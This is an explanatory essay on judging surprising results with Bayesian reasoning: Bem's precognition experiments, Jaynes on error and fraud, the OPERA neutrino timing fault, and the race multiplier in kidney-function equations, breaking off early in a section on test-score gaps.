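Two results from 2011 conflicted with what scientists had good reason to believe, whereas the deaths in the heart-rhythm trial and the gene variants linked to depression were only hard to explain. In a series of psychology experiments, students seemed to sense what a computer would select before it did so. In a physics experiment, particles called neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Both results passed the usual statistical tests, but most scientists disbelieved them on theoretical grounds. They were right about the neutrinos and, as far as anyone can tell, about the students.

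### Bem's nine experiments

Precognition is awareness of a future event that a person could not have inferred from anything known at the time. In *Feeling the Future* (2011), the American psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on it with more than 1,000 participants.

In Experiment 1, 100 students at Cornell University saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture and its side only after each guess. When the picture turned out to be erotic, the students had picked the correct side in 828 of 1,560 trials (53.1 per cent), where chance would give about 780. With other pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time.

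Other experiments reversed the order of familiar psychological effects. For example, people remember words better after practising them. Bem asked students to recall words from a list of 48, then had them practise half of the list, picked at random by computer. He reported that they had recalled more of the words they later practised than of the others.

Eight of Bem's nine experiments gave statistically significant results. The average effect was 0.22 standard deviations, which is small but typical of psychology. Chance alone would produce a combined result this strong about once in 75 billion tries. Bem acknowledged that nobody had a theory of how precognition could work. He thought this justified asking for unusually strong evidence, but not rejecting all evidence in advance.

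The random choice rules out most of the explanations that complicate medical studies, since no confounder can influence both a guess and a later random event. If people cannot sense the future, the extra hits must come from chance, a fault in the procedure or selective analysis. A theory that rules out precognition is therefore evidence against the association itself, whereas the lack of a mechanism for power lines was evidence against only one explanation of the association.

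### How much the data favoured precognition

In their reply, *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues argued that Bem had partly been exploring his data but had presented the results as tests of predictions. Experiment 1 included five kinds of picture, and only the erotic ones gave a positive result. With a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23 per cent. Bem did describe an effect for erotic pictures as his main hypothesis, but he had earlier advised students to search data from every angle for anything interesting.

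They also gave reasons for a very low prior probability. Nobody knows of an organ or nerve cell that could detect the future, and natural selection should have favoured any animal that had one. Casinos also make a profit, even though someone who could foresee the colour in roulette 53.1 per cent of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6 per cent chance of reaching a million euros before going broke. The casino argument does not depend on a mechanism, because it concerns whether the association appears outside the laboratory.

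"Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data: The Case of Psi" (Wagenmakers et al., 2011) illustrates the effect of a low prior by setting the prior probability of precognition at 10<sup>-20</sup>. A flawless experiment with a Bayes factor of 19 would raise it only to 1.9 × 10<sup>-19</sup>.

The Bayes factor from Bem's data depends on how large an effect one expects if precognition exists. Bem, Utts and Johnson objected in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?* that Wagenmakers and his colleagues had assumed effects that were far too large. Their assumptions gave a 57 per cent probability to effects of 0.8 standard deviations or more, which would be easy to notice in everyday life. Finding a small effect gives little support to a hypothesis that predicts large ones. Two other psychologists, Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey, objected that judging each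 experiment separately failed to account for the combined evidence from the whole series.

| Analysts | Method | Bayes factor for precognition over chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wagenmakers and colleagues | Each experiment separately, allowing for very large effects | Between 0.13 and 5.9 |
| Rouder and Morey | Pooled by type of material, leaving out three experiments that were hard to interpret | 1.6 for erotic pictures, 3.2 for neutral material, about 40 for other emotional material |
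| Bem and colleagues | All nine experiments together, expecting small effects | 13,669 |

Bem and his co-authors were right that it was more realistic to expect small effects. Rouder and Morey still thought that a factor of 40 should not persuade a sceptic, because the lack of a plausible mechanism justified starting with low odds for precognition. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against it would end at 25,000 to one against.

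All three analyses compare precognition only with chance, so none of the factors in the table accounts for possible flaws in the experiments.

### Mrs Stewart's 9,410 correct guesses

The physicist Edwin Jaynes explained why this matters in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* (2003), a section of his textbook on probability. In 1954, two British researchers, Samuel Soal and Frederick Bateman, published experiments in which a woman named Gloria Stewart tried to identify cards by telepathy. She had a one-in-five chance of being right on each of 37,100 trials, so guessing would have given about 7,420 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 77. She got 9,410 right, which is 25.8 standard deviations higher. If telepathy and chance are the only possibilities, the Bayes factor for telepathy is about 10<sup>136</sup>.

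Jaynes did not believe in Mrs Stewart's telepathy, and he showed that his disbelief was reasonable. Readers know only that somebody reported these figures. The researchers might have made recording errors or left out days when she did badly, she might have used a small mirror, or someone might have invented the results. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not they were intentional.

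Let ε be the probability that error or fraud would produce such a striking result if there were no telepathy, and let p be the probability that chance would do so in an honest, faultless experiment. Without telepathy, the probability of the result is

P(D | no telepathy) = ε + (1 − ε)p

With telepathy, the probability of the result is at most 1. The Bayes factor for telepathy therefore cannot exceed

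1 / [ε + (1 − ε)p]

which is always less than 1/ε. If error or fraud would produce such data 1 time in 100, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 100, however small p is.

Jaynes put the prior odds of extrasensory perception at about 1 to 10<sup>10</sup>. Multiplying these odds by 100 gives 1 to 10<sup>8</sup>, while the probability of deception rises from 1 per cent to near certainty because chance is no longer a credible explanation. More sensational data make chance less credible still, but do not help to distinguish telepathy from deception. Betty Markwick, a member of the Society for Psychical Research, later found strong evidence that Soal had manipulated the records of an earlier series with another subject.

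Bem had made a similar point. He used simple statistics partly because he thought a sceptical reader might reasonably suspect a hidden flaw in an unfamiliar analysis before accepting precognition.

### When better controls help

The table gives the largest possible Bayes factor for different risks of error.

| Probability that chance would produce the result | Error would produce it 1 time in 100 | Error would produce it 1 time in 10,000 | Error is impossible |
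| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | 9,901 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> | 100 | 10,000 | 10<sup>20</sup> |

If chance could easily have produced the result, researchers should collect more data, because better controls make little difference. Once chance is a much less likely explanation than error, more data from the same set-up add almost nothing, while a hundredfold reduction in the risk of error makes the result up to a hundred times stronger as evidence.

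This shows a problem with a calculation by Wagenmakers and colleagues. They estimated that about 2,000 participants performing as well as those in Experiment 1 would give a Bayes factor of roughly 10<sup>24</sup>, enough to overcome even their prior of 10<sup>-20</sup>. They added that the experiment would require the utmost care. But if a hidden fault produces such a result in 1 of every 1,000 careful experiments, the Bayes factor is at most 1,000 and the probability of precognition rises to at most 10<sup>-17</sup>.

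Ten laboratories could bring the same sceptic to about even odds, which one laboratory cannot do. If each has an independent 1 per cent risk of error, ten successes would multiply the odds by 100<sup>10</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>. The laboratories must not share a source of error, such as faulty software. They must also publish their failures, because ten successes mean little if ninety failures went unpublished.

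A correct, precise prediction also strengthens the evidence, because many faults can produce more hits than expected but few would produce a particular number. If a theory correctly predicted a hit rate that only one fault in fifty would produce, the limit would rise from 100 to 5,000. No existing theory of precognition makes such precise predictions, so supporters of precognition cannot gain evidence in this way.

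Jaynes met the same kind of disbelief in his own work. He and a colleague developed a way of analysing magnetic-resonance signals that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. At first, people thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that any method could be that good. Jaynes and his colleague gave away their programs so that doubters could try the method on their own data, and it eventually won acceptance.

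### Hume on miracles

The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar argument about miracles in 1748. He wrote that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the miracle to have happened. In terms of Bayes' rule, testimony makes a miracle more likely than not only if the miracle's prior odds are greater than the chance that people would have reported it even if it hadn't happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace agreed, and added that a story of a miracle makes it more probable that the storyteller is mistaken or lying.

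Hume's rule still allows evidence to establish an extraordinary event. The English mathematician Charles Babbage pointed out in 1837 that enough independent witnesses can outweigh any odds against an event, provided each tells the truth more often than not. The weak point, as in the calculation with ten laboratories, is the assumption of independence, which fails if the witnesses have talked to one another.

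People often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. On Jaynes's analysis, evidence is extraordinary if mistakes and fraud would hardly ever produce it, and a tiny p-value does not show that.

### The attempts to repeat Bem's results

Galak, LeBoeuf and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting the Past*, repeated the word-recall experiments seven times, with 3,289 participants in total. They chose approximate sample sizes beforehand and did not look at the results until each experiment had ended. Some participants took part online and might not have paid attention, so one experiment included a group who practised the words before the memory test, to check that practice could improve memory in such a sample. The researchers found no sign that practising after the test improved memory. Across all attempts to repeat the experiments, including those by other researchers, the average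 effect was 0.04 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero.

The Transparent Psi Project, which Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues published in 2023, went further in controlling for error. Sceptics and believers, including Bem, agreed on a procedure for repeating Experiment 1. The researchers fixed the analysis in advance and sent each result to a public archive as it came in, so nobody could leave out unfavourable results. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants were right 49.89 per cent of the time. Bem's 53.1 per cent is about 12 standard errors higher. The project's researchers concluded that known biases in methods, not extrasensory perception, probably explained the earlier positive findings, in a passage quoted in Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), a blog post with later additions.

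Nobody has shown exactly what produced Bem's results, but his raw data contain some clues. According to the blog Replication Index, whose author received the data from Bem in 2015, the effects tended to decline within the experiments, and Bem did not explain why. Experiment 5 combined two sets of 50 participants and Experiment 6 combined sets of 91, 19 and 40, although Bem's article did not mention this. Deciding afterwards which sets to combine would be a form of selective analysis.

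Supporters prefer to pool all the studies. Cardeña (2019), in *The Data Are Irrelevant*, cites an analysis of 90 experiments in which the studies done independently of Bem still showed an effect 4.16 standard errors from zero. But in a review in the Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a sceptic objected that most of the supposed replications predated Bem's article. As with the depression genes, pooling also does little to correct a tendency to publish mainly positive results.

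### A significant result in the wrong direction

*Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol* (Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of Experiment 1 so far, with 26,483 online participants. Its three studies followed the same agreed procedure. The researchers also ran the whole experiment with a random number generator making the guesses. A number generator presumably cannot foresee anything, so these runs could have revealed a hidden bias in the software. All of them gave results consistent with chance.

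| Study | Trials with erotic pictures | Correct guesses by people | What the researchers tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37,836 | 49.48 per cent | Whether people do better than chance |
| 2 | 127,000 | 49.65 per cent (p = 0.013) | Whether people do better or worse than chance |
| 3 | 217,800 | 50.07 per cent (p = 0.496) | Whether people do better or worse than chance |

Study 1 failed to repeat Bem's finding. Participants had done slightly worse than chance, so the researchers designed Study 2 to check whether this would happen again. It did, and the result was statistically significant. A believer in precognition could say that participants had sensed the erotic pictures and avoided them. The effect disappeared in Study 3, which had many more trials.

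The researchers considered whether the Study 2 result was a real effect that known physics cannot explain or a product of the method, such as a statistical false alarm. They judged the second explanation more plausible because the result had not recurred in Study 3 and there was no accepted theory of precognition. They still reported the deviation in full and called it an "unidentified laboratory phenomenon".

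The failure in Study 3 was the stronger of their two reasons. They had planned that study to detect a true hit rate of 49.61 per cent, the average of the first two studies. Study 2's result is about 22 times more probable at that rate than at 50 per cent, but Study 3's is about 8,000 times less probable. Together, the two results are nearly 400 times more probable under chance than under a steady effect of that size, and this ratio does not depend on one's views about physics.

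The lack of a theory matters more if someone proposes that the effect comes and goes. Some parapsychologists suggest that the experimenter's psychic powers can suppress it, or that the failure to repeat results is itself a psychic phenomenon. Because no theory specifies when this should happen, supporters of the effect can fit it to successes, failures and reversals alike, so none of these results gives it much support.

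### Were the data irrelevant?

The psychologists Arthur Reber and James Alcock argued in 2019 that nobody needs to examine such results. They were responding to a review in which Cardeña concluded that the evidence for precognition, telepathy and similar effects was about as good as that for accepted findings in psychology. Williams's *Should We Accept Arguments from Skeptics to Ignore the Psi Data?* (2019) quotes their explanation that they had not examined Cardeña's data because "the data are irrelevant". Reber and Alcock wrote that pigs cannot fly, so any data showing that pigs do fly must come from bad methods, bad analysis or fraud.

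Some critics argue that psychic effects are impossible because there is no causal mechanism for them, precognition would reverse cause and effect, and the effects would violate the laws of thermodynamics and do not weaken with distance as physical forces do.

The first of these shows only that the effects are unexplained. Williams replied that Newton's law of gravity also lacked a mechanism, an example Reber and Alcock mention themselves. The argument from distance is weak too, because a signal can fade and still carry the same message, as in a phone call between continents. On thermodynamics, Reber and Alcock claimed that precognition would create matter or energy out of a future that does not yet exist, but Williams knew of nobody who had proposed this.

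The order of cause and effect is a more serious problem. Williams and Cardeña both answer that some eminent physicists have thought precognition compatible with quantum mechanics, and Williams cites interpretations of the theory in which influences run backwards in time. But quantum mechanics also implies that nobody can use such influences to send a message, and Walleczek and colleagues point out that this holds under every interpretation, including those with backward influences. Measurements of two entangled particles are correlated even when the particles are far apart, but each result looks random by itself, and the correlation appears only when someone compares the two. A student who guessed a computer's later choice more often than expected by chance would be receiving a message of the kind the theory forbids.

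So the case against precognition is much stronger than a missing mechanism alone would make it, and a very low prior is reasonable. But the data still matter. Bem and colleagues note that, under Bayes' rule, no amount of data can raise a prior probability of exactly zero. Such a prior would be justified only if the physics could not possibly be wrong or incomplete. With a prior of 10<sup>-20</sup>, enough independent successes would eventually change a person's mind.

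Cardeña also points out that Reber and Alcock say parapsychology has failed to produce evidence while refusing to look at the evidence. They are inconsistent on this, because in their article in a sceptics' magazine they argue from data, remarking that almost all attempts by other laboratories to repeat Bem's results failed. This is a better argument than the one about pigs.

The physicist Sean Carroll, whom Williams quotes, takes a more defensible position. He says that investigations of psychic powers are not completely irrelevant, but that sloppy research is a far more likely explanation than a violation of well-tested physics, and that life is too short to examine every claim. A person can decline to spend time on a result without claiming that it could never matter.

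### Neutrinos that arrived 60 nanoseconds early

In September 2011, physicists reported a result that contradicted one of their best-supported theories. Their OPERA detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos from CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The neutrinos could travel the roughly 730 kilometres through rock because they hardly interact with matter. Light would cover that distance in 2.4 milliseconds, but the neutrinos seemed to arrive 60.7 nanoseconds sooner, which would put them about 18 metres ahead.

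The team put the statistical uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from clocks, cables and distances at 7.4. Together these come to

√(6.9² + 7.4²) ≈ 10.1 nanoseconds

so the neutrinos were six standard deviations early. Particle physicists normally announce a discovery at five. Chance would produce a deviation of six about once in 500 million times. But the figure of 7.4 nanoseconds covered only the sources of error the team had thought of.

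According to the theory of relativity, nothing that carries energy or information can travel faster than light. Most physicists therefore suspected a mistake, and one of them, Jim Al-Khalili, promised to eat his boxer shorts on live television if the result held up. In 1987, detectors had picked up neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before astronomers saw the light. If those neutrinos had been faster than light by the same proportion as OPERA's, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison was not decisive, because the neutrinos from the star had far less energy than CERN's, and the effect might have grown with energy.

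The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos travelling faster than light would lose much of their energy on the way by producing pairs of electrons and positrons. Physicists at ICARUS, another detector under the same mountain, looked for this loss and found that the neutrinos had their normal energies, which was further evidence against the faster-than-light result.

The OPERA team spent months looking for a fault before it announced the result. It offered no theoretical interpretation and asked other physicists to examine the measurement. Some members still thought the announcement was premature and left their names off the paper.

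Critics at first suspected the statistics. CERN had been producing neutrinos in pulses 10.5 microseconds long, more than 170 times the supposed head start. The OPERA team could not tell when within a pulse each neutrino had left, so it compared the overall shape of the pulses with the arrival times of some 16,000 neutrinos. In the autumn CERN sent pulses about 3 nanoseconds long, so the team could time each neutrino individually. OPERA recorded 20 of these neutrinos, and they also seemed to arrive about 62 nanoseconds early.

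The second measurement ruled out an error in matching the pulses but did not reduce the risk of a faulty clock, because both measurements relied on the same timing system.

Early in 2012, the team found that an optical fibre carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock was not properly screwed in. Less light got through, so the electronics took longer to register each signal. This put the clock about 73 nanoseconds behind, which made neutrinos appear to arrive too early by the same amount. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, had shifted the times by about 15 nanoseconds in the opposite direction.

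Physicists checked this explanation using particles from cosmic rays instead of neutrinos from CERN. These particles sometimes pass through both OPERA and LVD, another detector in the same laboratory. The physicists compared old records from the two detectors and found that OPERA's clock had lagged by about 73 nanoseconds from 2008 to the end of 2011. The size, direction and dates of the lag were consistent with the loose cable.

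Other experiments measured the neutrinos' speed independently. In March 2012 the ICARUS team reported that seven neutrinos from the short pulses had arrived within 0.3 nanoseconds of the expected time, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. In May CERN sent more short pulses, and all four detectors under the mountain, including the repaired OPERA, measured speeds consistent with that of light.

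### Suspecting a result and ignoring it

Someone who followed Reber and Alcock's advice would have correctly rejected the neutrino result before anyone inspected the cable, but would also have rejected the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was real. The two cases looked alike at first because each was a small, precise disagreement with a theory that had passed every previous test. Only further checks could show that the neutrino result was an instrument error and that Mercury's orbit did differ from the theory's prediction.

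The physicists' suspicion also guided their search for an error. They accepted that the detector had recorded those times, and inferred that the fault probably lay somewhere between CERN's clock and OPERA's. People then looked for the fault and found it. Savitz had suggested the same reasoning about power lines, that if an association is spurious, the error must be in the studies.

Nobody has found a single flaw that explains Bem's results, as the loose cable did in the neutrino experiment. The claim that there must be a flaw somewhere is a guess, even if a good one, until someone finds the flaw or the effect fails to appear under better controls. Large studies with better controls have now failed to find the effect reported in Experiment 1.

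A conflict between a measurement and a theory can also be resolved without rejecting either. For about twenty years, the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed slightly more magnetic than theory implied. Walleczek and colleagues cite this discrepancy as an anomaly that physicists had come close to confirming. The final measurements, in 2025, agreed with the earlier ones, but theorists had by then corrected their calculation of what the accepted theory implies, and the new figure matched the measurements.

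### Ruled out or only unexplained

Scientists have also made that mistake in less technical ways. Jaynes recalls that educated people in the 18th century dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. In 1803 a shower of stones fell near L'Aigle in Normandy, and French scientists who studied the fragments changed their minds. The laws of mechanics had never ruled out rocks in space, but people didn't know where the stones could have come from and mistook that for a reason why they could not fall.

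A critic who claims that a theory rules out an effect needs to show that the theory is well tested, applies to the case, and implies that the effect cannot happen. Relativity met these conditions for OPERA about as well as any theory could. The case against precognition is nearly as strong, though it depends on more assumptions about what a brain might detect. Reber and Alcock's complaint about the missing mechanism does not meet the conditions at all.

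The difference greatly affects what we can conclude from the same evidence. Suppose again that error would produce a result 1 time in 100, so the Bayes factor is at most 100.

| Prior probability of the claim | Highest probability after the result |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 92 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, as Jaynes thought for extrasensory perception | 1 in 100 million |

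Many unexplained claims in medicine and social science belong near the top of this table, as Doll and Hill's claim about smoking did in 1950. One good study can justify high confidence in such a claim, and critics have to argue about bias and confounding rather than the laws of nature.

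## Race in kidney-function formulas: using a group difference nobody had explained

From 1999, American doctors estimated kidney function with formulas that gave Black patients a higher figure than other patients with the same blood test result. Researchers had measured the difference behind these formulas several times in the United States, but nobody had fully explained it. No theory ruled it out either, so people argued about whether doctors should use the difference, and for which patients.

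### How laboratories estimate kidney function

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult has a GFR of around 100 millilitres per minute per 1.73 square metres of body surface. Doctors can measure it by injecting a substance that the kidneys remove and tracking how fast it disappears. This is too slow for routine use, so laboratories usually estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter less.

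Creatinine also depends on how much muscle people have and how much cooked meat they eat, so researchers looked for other variables to improve the estimate. *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999) used data on 1,628 patients with kidney disease, fitting an equation to 1,070 and testing it on the other 558. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, the researchers started with 16 candidate variables and used a statistical procedure to select the useful ones. The procedure selected race, among others, because Black patients had a higher measured GFR on average than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. A widely used version of the equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by 1.212.

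A 2009 equation, based on 8,254 people of whom nearly a third were Black, lowered the multiplier to 1.159. The US government's kidney institute gives the formula in NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*. For a man whose creatinine, C, is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it is

GFR = 141 × (C / 0.9)<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.993<sup>age</sup> × 1.159 [if Black]

Take a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6, which is four times 0.9. Without the multiplier, his estimate is

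141 × 4<sup>−1.209</sup> × 0.993<sup>55</sup> ≈ 18

With the multiplier, it is about 21. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that Americans can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their GFR falls below 20. The same blood test would have let a white man start waiting but not a Black man. For a Black man to qualify, his estimate without the multiplier had to fall below 17.3 (20/1.159). If his GFR was falling by 2 a year, that would have taken about 16 months longer than falling to 20.

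### The muscle explanation

The usual explanation was that Black Americans have more muscle on average and so produce more creatinine. The same blood level would then indicate healthier kidneys in a Black patient than in a white one. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, a 2023 defence of the multiplier, cites a national survey in which Black Americans had 11 per cent more muscle on average than white Americans. That makes the explanation plausible but does not show how much of the difference in creatinine comes from muscle.

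Hsu, Johansen and colleagues (2008), in *Higher serum creatinine concentrations in black patients with chronic kidney disease*, noted that people had largely assumed the explanation for the racial difference in creatinine. They tested it in dialysis patients, whose own kidneys filter very little, and found that body composition and nutrition did not fully account for the difference.

The most thorough test, *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), measured GFR in 1,248 Americans with kidney disease, 458 of whom were Black. At the same creatinine level, age and sex, Black participants had a GFR 12.8 per cent higher than the others. Allowing for height, body composition and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine reduced the difference to 8.7 per cent, so these measurements accounted for only about a third of it. Diet did not seem to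 explain the rest, since Black participants reported eating slightly less protein. The gut also removes some creatinine, but the researchers knew of no study that had compared this between groups.

Critics quoted in *Retaining Race* have called the muscle explanation "disproven", which goes too far. The study estimated muscle by passing a weak electric current through the body, and adjusting for such a rough estimate removes only part of muscle's effect. According to *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity*, a British study from 2021, an earlier analysis of the same group of patients had reached a very different result, in which including body composition cut the racial difference from 20 to 3.3 per cent. Muscle probably explains some of the difference, but nobody knows how much.

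### The multiplier in Africa, Europe and Brazil

Doctors also applied the American multiplier to Black patients in other countries, partly because of the argument about muscle. *Performance of glomerular filtration rate estimation equations in Congolese healthy adults* (2018) measured GFR in 93 randomly selected people in Kinshasa and found an average of 92.0. The older equation gave 105.5 with its multiplier and 87.2 without it. Estimates also improved without a multiplier for Kenyans with HIV (*Estimating Kidney Function in HIV-Infected Adults in Kenya*) and for Black Brazilians (*No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required*).

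In the British study, estimates for Black patients were about 20 too high with the multiplier. Without it, the errors were 6.7 and 2.4 for the two equations the researchers tested. Differences in weight do not explain why the multiplier failed in Britain. The Black British participants had an average body-mass index of 28.2, close to the 28.7 in the American study from 1999 and well above the 24 found in healthy Congolese and Ivorians.

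These results show that the American association did not carry over to other populations, even though their members would tick the same race box on an American form. They do not show that the association was an error.

Like the insurers' credit scores, an equation for GFR can make useful predictions without anyone knowing why its variables are predictive, and including race does not imply that race itself changes a person's creatinine. But a doctor needs to know whether the association holds for a particular patient, and that depends on what causes the association.

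Suppose that people with some unknown trait have a GFR 32 per cent higher than other people with the same creatinine. For simplicity, suppose also that half of Black Americans have the trait and nobody else does. A multiplier of 1.16 is then correct on average for Black Americans, but it makes the estimate 12 per cent too low for those with the trait and 16 per cent too high for those without it. In a country where nobody has the trait, the same multiplier makes every Black patient's estimate 16 per cent too high.

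If researchers knew what the trait was, they could measure it in each patient and leave race out of the formula. They could also predict where the multiplier would fail. Since they don't know, they can only find out whether the multiplier works in Kinshasa by measuring people's GFR there.

### Arguments for keeping and dropping it

The best argument for keeping the multiplier was that it made estimates for Black Americans more accurate. When Hsu, Yang and their co-authors fitted an equation without race to their own data, it underestimated Black participants' GFR by a median of 4.0. Including race cut the error to 1.1 and raised the share of estimates within 10 per cent of the measured value from 31 to 42 per cent. The researchers therefore opposed simply deleting the multiplier from formulas based on creatinine.

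Doctors also use GFR to set drug doses and to decide whether a patient can safely take certain drugs, such as the diabetes drug metformin. An estimate that is too low may keep a patient from getting a useful drug, and one that is too high may lead to a harmful dose. Deleting the multiplier lowers a Black patient's estimate by about 14 per cent. Among 9,522 Black adults, this would have raised the share classified as having kidney disease from 14.9 to 18.4 per cent, according to *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function*. Some of those newly classified would have benefited from earlier treatment, while others would have received a diagnosis they did not need.

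But for patients closer to needing a transplant, the 2009 equation was less accurate with the multiplier than without it. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) examined Black participants whose measured GFR was between 15 and 45. Their measured average was 31.8, and the equation gave 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it. Hsu and his colleagues got a different result partly because they had fitted a new, smaller multiplier to their own patients. Even within the United States, the best-fitting multiplier ranged from 1.212 in the first equation to 1.128 in their data.

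Race is also a crude category. The formula had one setting for Black patients and another for everyone else, so a person with one Black parent had to be counted as one or the other. Hsu and his colleagues replaced race with the percentage of a person's ancestry that was African, estimated from DNA, and the formula predicted kidney function about as accurately as it had with race. As the researchers pointed out, this does not show that the difference in creatinine is genetic, because ancestry in the United States is correlated with race and therefore with income, diet and much else.

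The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, used a score that rated kidneys from Black donors up to 20 per cent worse because they failed sooner on average. Part of the reason is probably a gene called APOL1. Roughly one Black American in eight has two copies of its high-risk variants, and kidneys from these donors tend to fail earlier. Because the score used race instead of the gene, it also marked down kidneys from the other seven. The new score has left race out since October 2024, and in its report on that score, OPTN (2025) called race "a poor proxy for human genetic variation".

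Nobody has found a comparable gene for creatinine. The lack of an explanation was a good reason to test the race multiplier before using it in other countries, but a weak reason to drop it, since it improved estimates for many Americans.

### The 2021 equation and cystatin C

In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force to reconsider the use of race. After about ten months, according to *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, it recommended that every US laboratory adopt a new equation. The group behind the 2009 equation had fitted the new one to the same data but left race out. The new equation gives the 55-year-old man in the example a GFR of 19, whatever his race.

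The developers then tested several equations on 4,050 other people, of whom 579 were Black. The table shows the median errors.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high |

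The 2021 creatinine equation leaves the same gap between the groups as deleting the multiplier, about 7.6, but splits the error between them. The split depends on how many Black people were in the data used to fit the equation. The developers estimated that, compared with the 2009 equation, it would raise the share of Black adults classified as having kidney disease from 14.3 to 16.3 per cent and lower the share among other adults from 11.7 to 10.3 per cent. The second change would remove the diagnosis from about 3 million people, some of whom might miss treatment they need.

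For an individual patient, all of these average errors are small compared with the method's overall imprecision. Every creatinine equation in the table missed the measured GFR by more than 30 per cent in at least one person in ten.

Cystatin C is a protein that most cells in the body produce, and its level depends less on muscle than creatinine's does. Hsu and his colleagues found that cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03 per cent between Black and other participants with the same GFR, age and sex. An equation based on cystatin C was about as accurate for Black participants as a creatinine equation that included race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a 2024 review, also describes cystatin C as promising. The test costs more, and laboratories still have to standardise it.

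Doctors can thus avoid the racial difference in creatinine, without explaining it, by measuring cystatin C instead. But Hsu and his colleagues warned that their results might not apply outside the United States. A European equation adjusts for differences in creatinine between populations by dividing each patient's level by the average for healthy people in the same population. *Importance of Creatinine Generation Rate in Estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2025) offers a mathematical argument for this method, but someone still has to decide which population a patient belongs to.

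### Transplants since the change

OPTN banned formulas that include race from transplant listings in July 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to identify Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier and to credit them with the lost time (UNOS, *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*). OPTN (2024) reported that Black patients' chance of receiving a transplant within a year of joining the list had risen by 3.2 percentage points. Deaths on the waiting list fell in every racial group, so the new rules are unlikely to be the only reason for the fall among Black patients.

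A larger study, published in March 2026, covered 181,314 transplant candidates, of whom 21,119 had received extra waiting time by June 2025, HealthDay reported. The median credit was 1.7 years, compared with a typical wait of three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The researchers linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*. They found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants among other candidates, ConsultantLive reported.

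At one hospital, 104 of 274 eligible patients got no credit because the necessary laboratory records were unavailable, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026).

These studies suggest that the policy helped Black patients get kidneys sooner. They are not evidence that the old estimates were wrong, because extra waiting time moves people up the list even if their estimates were accurate. An OPTN leaflet told patients that the old test "makes Black patients' kidney function look better than it is". On average it did, by 3 or 4 in the American comparisons with measured GFR, but deleting the multiplier would have made their kidney function look worse than it was, by between 1.7 and 7.1.

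McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that hospitals have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged American hospitals to use estimates without race for drug decisions too. A lower estimate benefits a patient near the single cutoff for a transplant waiting list, but with drugs an error in either direction can do harm. The case for adding cystatin C is therefore strongest when a useful dose is close to a dangerous one.

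## Test-score gaps between racial groups: a measured difference and its disputed causes

Doctors could use the racial difference in creatinine without knowing its cause. The average difference in test scores between Black and white Americans is also well measured, but people mainly argue about its cause. Some psychologists, often called hereditarians, hold that genetic differences between the groups explain part of the gap. Most geneticists who have written on the subject reply that nobody has shown this.

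### The measured gap

Psychologists scale IQ tests to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. For much of the 20th century, Black Americans scored about 15 points lower on average than white Americans. Block (1996), a leading critic of genetic explanations, accepts this figure in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*. With a gap of that size, about 16 per cent of Black Americans score above the white average. The difference between the two averages accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in scores across the two groups.

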